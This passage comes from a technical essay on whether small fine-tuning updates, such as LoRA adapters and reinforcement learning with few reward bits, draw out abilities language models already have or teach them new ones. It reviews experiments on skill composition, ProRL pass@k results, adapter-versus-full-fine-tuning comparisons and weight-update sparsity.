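This gives the elicitation view some support, but Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret it in terms of compression. A better pretrained model shortens the description of a new task. Someone who plays chess can learn a variant from one paragraph of new rules. The paragraph is short because they know chess, but they couldn't play the variant before they read it.

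Intrinsic dimension is also an imperfect measure. According to *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026), the estimate depends on the optimiser and on how close to full performance the result must be. A good solution may exist within the allowed directions even if training doesn't find it.

### One bit is a maximum

Schulman and his colleagues prove that their count is an upper limit for the kind of reinforcement learning they used. The update from one attempt is G = S × A. S describes how to change each weight to make the attempt more likely. A, the advantage, is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. S may contain billions of numbers, but the model computes it from its own attempt without knowing whether the answer is right. Only A depends on the check, so

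I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

The left side is the information the update contains about the reward rule R, given the training so far. The right side is the entropy of A, which measures how unpredictable A is. Subtracting the average adds no information, since 32 right-or-wrong results contain at most 32 bits.

The actual amount can be much lower. If a model succeeds with probability p, one result carries at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. For the 320,000 attempts in the MATH experiment, this gives:

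| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Maximum over 320,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 320,000 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 150,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 26,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 3,700 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The limit covers only the information in the rewards, though training also uses the text of the problems and the model's own writing. But anyone with the base model, the problems, the training program and its random seed would need only the list of rewards to repeat the run and get the same weights, provided the hardware behaved identically. This is true even for full fine-tuning, which can change billions of weights.

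### Whether a weak signal favours elicitation

Someone who favours elicitation could use the same count to argue that reinforcement learning supplies too little information to teach the model much. The table partly supports this, since rewards carry the most information when a model already succeeds about half the time. Plain reinforcement learning therefore works best on abilities the model can already use some of the time. But a low success rate can rise during training, and early successes can make harder problems solvable later.

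The total amount of information is not trivial either. As plain text, 320,000 bits would store about 7,000 words, and the 5.3 million bits for R1-Zero would store a novel.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, draws a different conclusion from the same arithmetic in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that a model gets about 3 bits of information per token for most of pretraining. By his estimate, reinforcement learning supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token when an attempt takes more than 10,000 tokens, and less than a millionth of a bit per token on tasks that take a million tokens. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the same puzzle of how reinforcement learning can work with so little information.

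Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in great depth, but that these skills don't carry over to other areas as those from pretraining do. His examples include programs that learned to play Go and Atari games far better than people. So he accepts that the training signal is weak without concluding that the ability was already there. He also warns that these amounts of information are maximums, and that one bit of information about whether an answer was right may be worth more than one bit about the wording of an internet comment.

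Experiments on what the base model contributes are more informative. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took copies of OLMo-2 7B saved at different stages of its original training and trained them on synthetic arithmetic problems. Two copies that started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same kind of correct rewards, so their starting accuracy didn't predict how much they could gain.

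The researchers also assigned rewards by coin toss, so they carried no information about which answers were right. A copy from the end of pretraining gained only 4.3 percentage points on average. A copy from slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen data, gained 26.8 points on average, and four of its eight runs reached 59% or more. The random rewards couldn't have taught it the right answers, so this is good evidence that the later copy already had much of what it needed. The effect was unreliable, though, and some later copies got worse on average.

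In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained both copies on the same written attempts, with the same random rewards and the same starting LoRA weights. When the later copy had written the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. The two adapters were the same size, so no one could have told from their size which copy had more ability to bring out.

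## The case that a small update can add a new ability

A child who can multiply, subtract and compare numbers may still be unable to do long division. The rules for long division fit in a short paragraph because they only explain how to combine skills the child already has. The third view of small updates is that fine-tuning can do something similar for a language model. The base model already has the component skills, and a small weight update adds a way of combining them that the model didn't use before.

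If this is right, an update can create a new skill even when it is too small to hold the whole skill. Suppose a model knows 25 functions that each change a piece of text. There are 25 × 25 = 625 ways to apply one function and then another, and it takes fewer than 10 bits to specify any one of them. A general rule, such as "work out the inner function first, then apply the outer one to the result", covers all 625 and fits in one sentence. The update only needs room for the rule, because the model already knows the functions.

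### Why a few bits can change so much

Reinforcement learning can change a model quickly even though it supplies few bits of information. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic puzzles in two ways, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suited one type of puzzle and did badly on the other, and at first the model chose between them at random. After about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it matched the method to the puzzle. Those steps supplied at most about 10,000 right-or-wrong rewards, or 10,000 bits. By the end of training, accuracy on longer puzzles had risen from 47% to 96%.

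At 1 bit per token, 10,000 tokens of ordinary text would carry as much information, but training on them would hardly improve the model at anything. Most of that information, like most of the information in SFT demonstrations, is about incidental wording, which is noise for a model learning to solve problems. A reward depends only on whether the model succeeds.

Noise also limits pretraining. When developers lower the learning rate near the end, the noise averages out better and the model's predictions suddenly improve. This improvement is spread thinly across all kinds of text, while reinforcement learning concentrates its improvement on one kind of task.

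This is all consistent with the bit count that Thinking Machines used to explain why adapters work, but that count only shows whether an adapter has room for what the model learns. If some bits are more valuable than others, it also matters how many well-chosen bits the base model needs to gain the ability. Reinforcement learning can supply a small number of them, but far too few to teach a model a language from scratch. Programs that learned Atari games from rewards alone started with almost no knowledge, so they needed enormous amounts of practice.

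An update of only a few bits may be enough to give the base model a new combination of familiar skills. It may also be enough to bring out a familiar skill that the model rarely uses, so experiments are needed to distinguish the two cases.

### Training a model to combine functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed such an experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that transform text, for example by sorting the letters or removing repeated neighbouring letters. The functions had meaningless names like func_16, which gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct no information about what they did.

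In the first stage, the model saw a function's code and worked out its result on a given text. The researchers kept about 116,000 correct solutions, removed the code from their prompts and fine-tuned the model on these edited examples. This method, rejection fine-tuning (RFT), is SFT on a model's own correct answers. Afterwards the model had to remember what each function did.

In the second stage, the problems combined functions, and the model didn't see their code. Sorting the letters of "banana" and then removing adjacent repeats gives "abn", while the opposite order gives "aaabnn", so the model had to apply the functions in the right order. It made 16 attempts at each problem and was rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers trained it on combinations from one group of functions and tested it on combinations from another. It had practised the test functions individually, but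 this training had never combined them.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

On problems combining four functions, the model's accuracy rose from 1% to about 15% after reinforcement learning on pairs of functions. Before this training, more than half of its responses to three-function problems ignored the combination, for instance by working out only one function. Afterwards none did, and most of its errors came from getting a single function wrong.

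The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown scored about 17% on problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on combinations of text functions, but not on Countdown, it scored 35%. A model that had the same reinforcement learning but hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. The training had taught a fairly general way of combining skills, but it couldn't make up for not knowing the basics of the new task.

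Yuan and colleagues don't report the size of the weight update. One pass through their 50,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each, would supply at most 800,000 bits, well below the estimated 6 million that a rank-1 adapter for a Llama of this size can hold. So what the model learned about combining functions would probably fit in a small adapter, although they didn't test one.

### Whether the model already knew how to combine

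Before the second stage, the model already solved about 5% of the three-function problems. In pretraining, it had presumably also seen a lot of code, where functions often call one another. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) object in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that Yuan and colleagues therefore can't easily separate a new skill from a stronger version of an old one.

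Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch so that they could control what it had seen. Its pretraining data showed rules for replacing symbols, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", applied one at a time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. Harder strings took too many steps to fit within that limit, and the model learned to merge steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a".

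On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model failed all 32 problems even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. The length limit explains part of the improvement, since the pretrained model might have solved more problems if it had room to write out every step. But its pretraining data did not contain the shortcuts.

RFT also produced shortcuts, but many more of them were invalid. A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer, and RFT trains the model to copy the whole solution. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures. This difference may also explain part of RFT's poor result in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

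Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one gate (a basic logical operation) at a time. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for this method, with 16 attempts at each. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved such circuits even with 1,024 attempts. The researchers also tested it on a shortcut that training had never required, and it applied the shortcut correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

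Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result when they chained their arithmetic puzzles, so that solving each one required the answer to the one before. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's accuracy on chains of three to five puzzles if SFT had included chains of two. It didn't help if SFT had included only single puzzles, even though the model could solve each puzzle in the chain. They conclude that reinforcement learning can extend the ability to combine skills but doesn't create it.

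The difference may come from the length of the chains that reinforcement learning started with. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes got right, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three parts. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning on chains of four text functions never reached 3% accuracy. SFT on combined examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

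Practising skills separately doesn't seem to be enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training gave the models no incentive to combine the skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise recommends training on combined tasks, which also improves the individual skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model could therefore combine steps fairly often even without training on pairs.

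A model might also solve longer chains just by repeating a familiar procedure more times. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) therefore examines the structure of solutions to Countdown. After reinforcement learning, models solved both longer problems and problems with unfamiliar structures, though some lopsided structures remained difficult.

### The claim that long training reaches new solutions

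These experiments mostly use artificial tasks. NVIDIA's 2025 ProRL project makes a broader claim. As NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* summarises it, many more steps of reinforcement learning can expand what a language model is able to reason about. Researchers usually test this by counting the problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, before and after training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) had concluded that current methods leave models within the limits of their base models.

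The main published challenge to ProRL comes from a group that includes some of its own researchers. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared two ProRL models with their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 3,404 questions. They allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test:

| Solved at least once by | ProRL version 1 | ProRL version 2 |
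|---|---|---|
| Both models | 2,400 | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model | 36 | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 163 | 175 |
| Neither model | 805 | 793 |

The ProRL models lost access to more solutions than they gained, but they were much more reliable on a single attempt. On a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, in which connected points must have different colours, ProRL solved 96% at the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle.

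The losses don't rule out new abilities, since a model can gain one ability while losing others. But a question that only the ProRL model solved isn't necessarily evidence of a new ability, because the difference could be due to chance. Suppose both models solve a question once in 5,000 attempts on average. If each makes 8,192 attempts, there is about a 16% chance that only the ProRL model will solve it.

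ProRL's strongest examples are three types of puzzle that Wu and colleagues found: boxnet, arc_1d and a different set of graph-colouring puzzles. ProRL still solved more of these than the starting model at the largest number of attempts they tried. This lead is harder to explain by luck, but the starting model might still catch up given more attempts.

Gains on easier problems look more like elicitation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the model could solve all 29 even before that training. In a related experiment, training for another 2,000 steps after progress had apparently stopped raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. The paper describes this as a modest but real gain in reasoning. But NVIDIA reports that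 ProRL's progress slowed after thousands of steps and sometimes reversed.

### Taught or elicited?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that a model could learn to build longer combinations from shorter ones, but they call this improving an existing strategy. On this point, the two groups disagree mainly about the word "new". One could similarly say that a child taught long division has learned a new skill, or has learned to use multiplication and subtraction better.

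They also disagree on the factual question of whether reinforcement learning can get a model to combine skills if nobody has shown it examples of combining them. Experiments can settle this for a particular model and task. They can also measure how often the base model finds the combination within a fixed number of attempts and tokens, and whether the trained model can apply that combination to parts it never combined in training. People who accept all these results can still disagree about which word to use.

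The argument from size has to change in either case. If a small update can supply a missing combination of parts, its size shows at most that the base model had those parts. The base model may still have been unable, in practice, to do what the fine-tuned model does.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about small updates because they trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights. The adapter had rank 64, which is far larger than a rank-1 adapter, let alone a 13-parameter update. It was enough to extend two-part combinations to five parts, but only after the model had seen two-part examples.

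## How closely low-rank adapters match full fine-tuning on long reasoning traces

Much of the dispute over small updates depends on whether a low-rank adapter can get a model to reason in long chains of thought about as well as full fine-tuning can. It does in some experiments but not in others.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, made an early case for it. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and collected 12,000 mathematics and 5,000 programming solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of about the same size, keeping only solutions with correct answers. They then trained on 7,000 or 17,000 of these traces, using either full SFT or a rank-64 adapter:

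| Test | Untrained | Full, 7,000 | LoRA, 7,000 | Full, 17,000 | LoRA, 17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.8 | 87.8 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 47.6 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.9 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 56.2 |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the adapter nearly matched full fine-tuning on the three larger tests, trailing in all six comparisons by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Its recovery share was between 81% and 99% on OlympiadBench and LiveCodeBench, and 60% on MATH-500, where there was little to gain. They conclude that the adapter did as well as full fine-tuning or better. That is true on average, but its lead comes entirely from the two smallest tests, the AIME and the AMC, and the 20-point difference on the AMC amounts to eight problems.

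The source of the traces mattered more than the training method. Full SFT on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek R1 raised the AIME score to 56.7%, compared with 33.3% for the same number of traces from QwQ. If the traces only switched on an ability the model already had, it's not obvious why a stronger teacher should help so much. However, a stronger teacher may demonstrate good habits more clearly.

### What "structure, not content" supports

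The subtitle of the paper claims that structure, not content, is what matters. To test this, Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct mathematics traces, damaged them in different ways and trained the same base model on each version. When they deleted, shuffled or replaced steps, they changed only the reasoning and left the final write-up of the solution intact. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests, and the last column follows from them:

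| Training traces | Average score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 56.7 | 0% |
| Undamaged | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 67% |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | 66% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | 55% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | none |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 58% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 5% |
| 33% of steps deleted | 62.3 | 58% |
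| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | none |
| 67% of steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 52.0 | none |

Heavily shuffling the steps in the training traces wiped out the gain, but putting a lot of nonsense within the steps did not. The models trained on shuffled traces still wrote long answers full of reasoning keywords. More than 92% of the responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on traces with 67% of the steps deleted, the model wrote nine times as much as before and scored lower. Longer answers alone therefore can't explain the gain, though Morris and colleagues suggested that length may explain much of the effect of their tiny updates.

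A model can't learn arithmetic from traces in which most of the digits are random, so it must have learned arithmetic earlier. For this part of the skill, the result supports elicitation. It doesn't show whether the structure (the habit of trying an approach, checking it and going back) was already in the base model's weights or came from the traces, because a model trained on shuffled traces would do badly either way.

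Content also matters more than the slogan implies. Wrong answers, missing keywords and random digits reduced the gain by a third to nearly half, about as much as shuffling or deleting a third of the steps. A trace with a wrong answer may still contain mostly correct steps. Some of these differences are probably noise, since removing 20% of the keywords gave a lower score (62.3) than removing all of them.

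Li and colleagues connect these tests to their adapter result. They suggest long reasoning may depend on learning structured patterns instead of acquiring deep knowledge, and an adapter has room for such patterns. This is a reasonable explanation for why adapters work, but a pattern that fits in an adapter can still be new to the model.

### Long traces and looping models

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result in *Amplify Adjacent Token Differences*. They trained models on short and long solutions to the same mathematics questions. A rank-32 adapter matched full fine-tuning on the short solutions but did clearly worse on the long ones. Many of the models trained on long solutions repeated the same steps until they reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. More than 80% of the responses that hit the limit contained exact repetition.

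Higher ranks reduced the looping. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of AIME responses that ran over the limit fell from 60.9% at rank 64 to 30.4% at rank 256. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests after training on 20,000 long traces, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 128 | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.0 (55.9%) | 27.8 (42.3%) | 30.0 (32.3%) |
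| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.3 (24.7%) | 47.1 (23.7%) | 50.4 (15.0%) |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 35.5 (13.7%) | 30.7 (22.4%) | 33.7 (15.8%) |

Looping could explain the adapters' lower scores on Llama, but not on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen at rank 128, where the adapter looped slightly less than the fully fine-tuned model and still scored 2.2 points lower.

The two groups used very similar recipes:

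| | Li and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 32 billion | 3 to 8 billion |
| Traces | 7,000 or 17,000 from QwQ, mathematics and programming | 20,000 from R1, mathematics only, up to 16,000 tokens each |
| Rank | 64 | 32 to 256 |
| Learning rate, full | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Learning rate, LoRA | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 96 | 96 |

The learning rates are identical, so they can't explain the conflict. Model size probably explains some of it. Rank 64 means a much bigger adapter on a bigger model. A rank-64 adapter on Qwen2.5-32B has about 540 million parameters if it covers all the weight matrices, while a rank-32 adapter on Qwen2.5-7B has 81 million. Xu and colleagues' adapter for the 7-billion-parameter model overtook full fine-tuning at rank 256, with 640 million parameters. But their rank-256 adapter for Llama was slightly larger and didn't catch up with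 full fine-tuning. The larger Qwen model may also have needed to learn less.

The scoring differed too. Xu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each AIME and AMC problem. Li and colleagues' scores on these tests all correspond to whole numbers of problems solved, which is consistent with one attempt at each. With only one attempt at each of 30 or 40 problems, a gap of 2 points could easily go undetected.

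Thinking Machines' bit count helps explain why long traces are harder for a small adapter. At 1 bit per token, 20,000 solutions of 1,000 tokens supply about 20 million bits, and 20,000 solutions of 16,000 tokens, the maximum length here, would supply 320 million. A rank-32 adapter on the 7-billion-parameter model has room for about 160 million bits, so it could hold the short solutions but might fill up on the long ones, as the lower-rank adapters seemed to do on OpenThoughts3. Capacity doesn't explain everything, because a rank-128 adapter on the same model had room for about 640 million bits and still fell short. Xu and colleagues used one learning rate for each method, and better tuning might have closed the gap.

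Full fine-tuning could also have done better. It can reach any set of weights that an adapter can, so when an adapter wins, the training recipe must have kept full fine-tuning from finding weights as good. After full fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen model exceeded the length limit in more than half of its responses, which is a low baseline for an adapter to beat. Xu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 to 80,000 traces. A rank-296 adapter beat full fine-tuning at every size, but its advantage in avoiding loops shrank as the data grew.

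### Adapters trained by reinforcement learning

Adapter capacity should matter less in reinforcement learning, which supplies far fewer bits of information. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and compared them with five published models that other groups had trained from the same base model, on the same datasets, using reinforcement learning on all the weights. On six tests, mostly of mathematics, the adapters averaged 48.2% to 50.6%, the fully trained models 41.6% to 48.7%, and the base model 41.2%. Changing the adapter rank from 4 to 64 made little difference. Training and evaluating the best adapter cost about 9 dollars.

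The comparison overstates the adapters' performance. Wang and colleagues tested each adapter at several points in training and reported its best result, so they used the same tests to choose the checkpoint and to score it. The base model's score may also have been low by chance. They measured it at 23.3% on the 2024 AIME, or 7 problems out of 30, while *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* reported 32.4% for the same model, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Different settings could explain part of that gap, but the lower starting score makes the improvement look much larger.

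The overall scores in that second paper, which put standard LoRA behind full fine-tuning, don't equal the plain averages of the six test scores listed beside them. The plain averages are harsher on adapters:

| Method | Reported overall score | Plain average of the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
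| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6 | 40.6 |

By the plain average, a standard rank-32 LoRA adapter gained nothing. But the researchers used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for every method in the main comparison, and the other rates they tried for LoRA were lower. If adapters learn best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines found, the shared rate was too low for them. Low rank was not an obstacle in itself, because DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, beat full fine-tuning while also at rank 32.

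The type of adapter can matter a great deal. PiSSA, which starts the adapter on the strongest directions of each weight matrix, collapsed to 0.2%. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning needs to change the weaker directions instead. But TinyLoRA also works entirely within a matrix's strongest directions and trains well, so this explanation must be incomplete.

*ETR* (2026), which uses a reward designed to make reasoning more efficient, reports a closer match. Full fine-tuning reached 68.0% accuracy, while low-rank adapters reached 65.0% at rank 16, 68.0% at rank 32 and 67.8% at rank 64. So even in reinforcement learning, some recipes need more than the lowest ranks to match full fine-tuning.

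Wang and colleagues hypothesize that their adapters succeed because LoRA quickly adapts the model to the form of reasoning that earns rewards and leaves its knowledge mostly alone. As evidence, they point out that the best version of each adapter appeared around when response length and the separate reward for correct formatting became unstable, while the reward for correct answers showed no turning point. The timing fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that the format caused the improvement. The base model had already learned from R1's reasoning traces, so it wrote long chains of thought from the start. The adapters could refine this ability, but the experiment can't show whether they could have taught the model to do it.

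### Equal scores from different weights

Two fine-tuned models with the same reasoning score can differ in how much of their earlier abilities they have lost. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) measured this loss before long reasoning traces were common. After training on programming instructions, a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on tests of its earlier abilities, while one with a rank-64 adapter scored 0.509. In mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for a rank-256 adapter. Adapters often retained more but learned less of the new task. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA still caused substantial forgetting, and that a penalty on harmful weight changes recovered about 4 percentage points.

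In Li and colleagues' experiments with long traces, adapters did not consistently preserve the model's earlier performance better than full SFT. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 42.3% on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in several languages. After training on 17,000 QwQ traces, it scored 33.0% with full SFT and 30.6% with the adapter. With R1 traces, it scored 33.7% with full SFT and 38.7% with a rank-256 adapter.

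*Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita, 2026) reports better retention on a narrower task. The researchers trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen3-8B to classify 200,000 financial headlines. In the five best settings, accuracy rose from 77% to between 80% and 81%, while scores for general knowledge, science and following instructions stayed the same or rose slightly. But the researchers had picked these settings from 432 training runs because they improved on the original model in every test. Adding a larger model's reasoning traces to the training data also changed the general scores little. Those traces averaged only 474 tokens, however, and without a fully fine-tuned model for comparison, the study can't show that low rank protected the model's abilities.

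Adapters and full fine-tuning also change the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) used singular value decomposition to compare the strongest directions in each matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing directions, while LoRA often added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals. The researchers call these intruder dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared in adapters up to at least rank 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none, and its matrices looked much like those of the fully fine-tuned model.

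When the researchers weakened the intruder dimensions after training, the model recovered much of its original ability to predict ordinary text and lost little accuracy on the new task. Models trained with LoRA usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned models, even when both had learned the task equally well, but with some choices of learning rate and α they forgot more. They also tended to forget more when trained on several tasks in a row, because intruder dimensions accumulated.

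A new direction in a weight matrix could store something the model didn't know, or it could activate something the model already knew. New directions alone therefore don't show what the model has learned, and equal scores don't mean that an adapter is a compressed version of the full update.

### When an adapter is enough

An adapter is most likely to match full fine-tuning under these conditions:

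- **Rank and amount of data:** The adapter needs room for what the traces contain. Rank 1 was enough for most of the gain from Ward and colleagues' 1,000 traces, but with 20,000 long traces, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters needed about rank 256 to come close to full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning often needs much less.
- **Layers:** Adapters should cover the feed-forward matrices, not just the attention matrices.
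- **Learning rate:** Adapters can be more sensitive to a poor choice than full fine-tuning is. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of classifying unsafe prompts, a rate chosen in advance cost LoRA 3.4 points compared with its best rate and cost full fine-tuning only 0.2. Full fine-tuning led by about 2 points at the rates chosen in advance, so poor tuning could account for the whole lead.

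Comparing a low-rank adapter with full fine-tuning can't by itself show whether training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one, because the comparison doesn't measure what the base model could do beforehand. Even if the two trained models performed equally well, the ability could be new. If the low-rank adapter did worse, for example by leaving the model stuck in loops, it may have failed to bring out an ability the model already had.

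Li and colleagues tested base models directly, giving several of them up to 128 attempts at each OlympiadBench problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. After fine-tuning, a model solved about as many problems in one attempt as it had solved in 2 to 16 attempts before. Models that gained little from extra attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, also gained little from fine-tuning. This is much better evidence for elicitation than parity between low-rank and full fine-tuning, because it shows that the base models could already find correct solutions in fairly few attempts. But two models with the same total score can solve different problems, so a fine-tuned model may still have solved some that its base model almost never could.

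## Whether reinforcement learning really changes only a few weights

A LoRA adapter is small because the trainer chooses its size, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. In May 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged even in full fine-tuning. They concluded that it trains only a small "subnetwork" inside the model. If they are right, the base model may already contain a part for reasoning that only needs adjusting, which would support the elicitation view.

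### The finding that most weights stay the same

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001 after training. In their main results, reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. The figure for one model in the appendix was lower, at 53%.

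Even so, the 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion weights that did change come to about 94 billion. The changes were spread almost evenly across the layers. Rounding may help explain why the updates have nearly full rank, because setting some entries of a low-rank matrix to zero usually raises its rank.

The researchers then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough to reproduce the result of a full run. They noted which weights had changed in the full run, returned to the starting model, and trained it again with all the other weights frozen. They used PRIME, a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards intermediate steps, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The retrained and fully trained models had the same values for 90.5% of weights with PRIME and 94% with DPO. The retrained model also scored slightly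 higher, for example 72.2% against 69.8% on MATH-500 with PRIME.

The match is less impressive because the frozen weights agree by construction. In the published PRIME model, 77% of weights were unchanged. If the experiment froze the same share, only about 59% of the weights it trained ended up matching. All the weights matched when the researchers loosened the tolerance to 0.0001, but at their learning rate a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far. Many weights in the untrained model might also match within that tolerance.

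Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed changed many of the same weights. Each run changed about 37% of the weights, so by chance about 37% of the weights changed in one run would also have changed in the other. The actual overlap was about 60%.

### A test suited to BF16

A fixed tolerance doesn't suit the 16-bit format BF16, because the gaps between neighbouring values are wider for larger numbers. BF16 has 128 values between 1 and 2, another 128 between 2 and 4, and so on for each doubling. Below about 0.002, the gaps are smaller than the tolerance of 0.00001, so a weight can change and still be counted as unchanged. With a much stricter tolerance, the share of weights counted as unchanged in one of Mukherjee and colleagues' models fell from 96% to 72%.

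In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the changed weights, treating two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.1% of the larger one. Neighbouring BF16 values always differ by more than that, so a weight counted as unchanged only if its stored value stayed exactly the same.

By this test, between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, and between 0.6% and 19% after SFT. The contrast is still large, but the figures for reinforcement learning vary widely. The two ProRL models, which NVIDIA trained for unusually long, had the fewest unchanged weights, at 38% and 36%. In three other models with the same starting point, 46% to 54% were unchanged. Longer training may account for some of this difference. Mukherjee and colleagues also saw the unchanged share fall during a PRIME run, although it levelled off at around 80%.

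Zhu and colleagues compared which weights changed in five training runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and several training methods. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the layer they report, this ratio averaged about 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. This measure is stricter than the one Mukherjee and colleagues used, on which the same result would be an overlap of roughly 73%, against 60% by chance, if the runs changed equally many weights.

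The changes formed stripes along certain rows or columns of the matrices. The stripes appeared early in training and became denser as it went on. Zhu and colleagues found similar stripes in Llama and Mistral models.

### How rounding hides a training step

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that training pushes on nearly all of the weights. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, they report that about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the push on each weight at each step. Mukherjee and colleagues describe most weights as untouched throughout training, which suggests instead that training never pushed on them.

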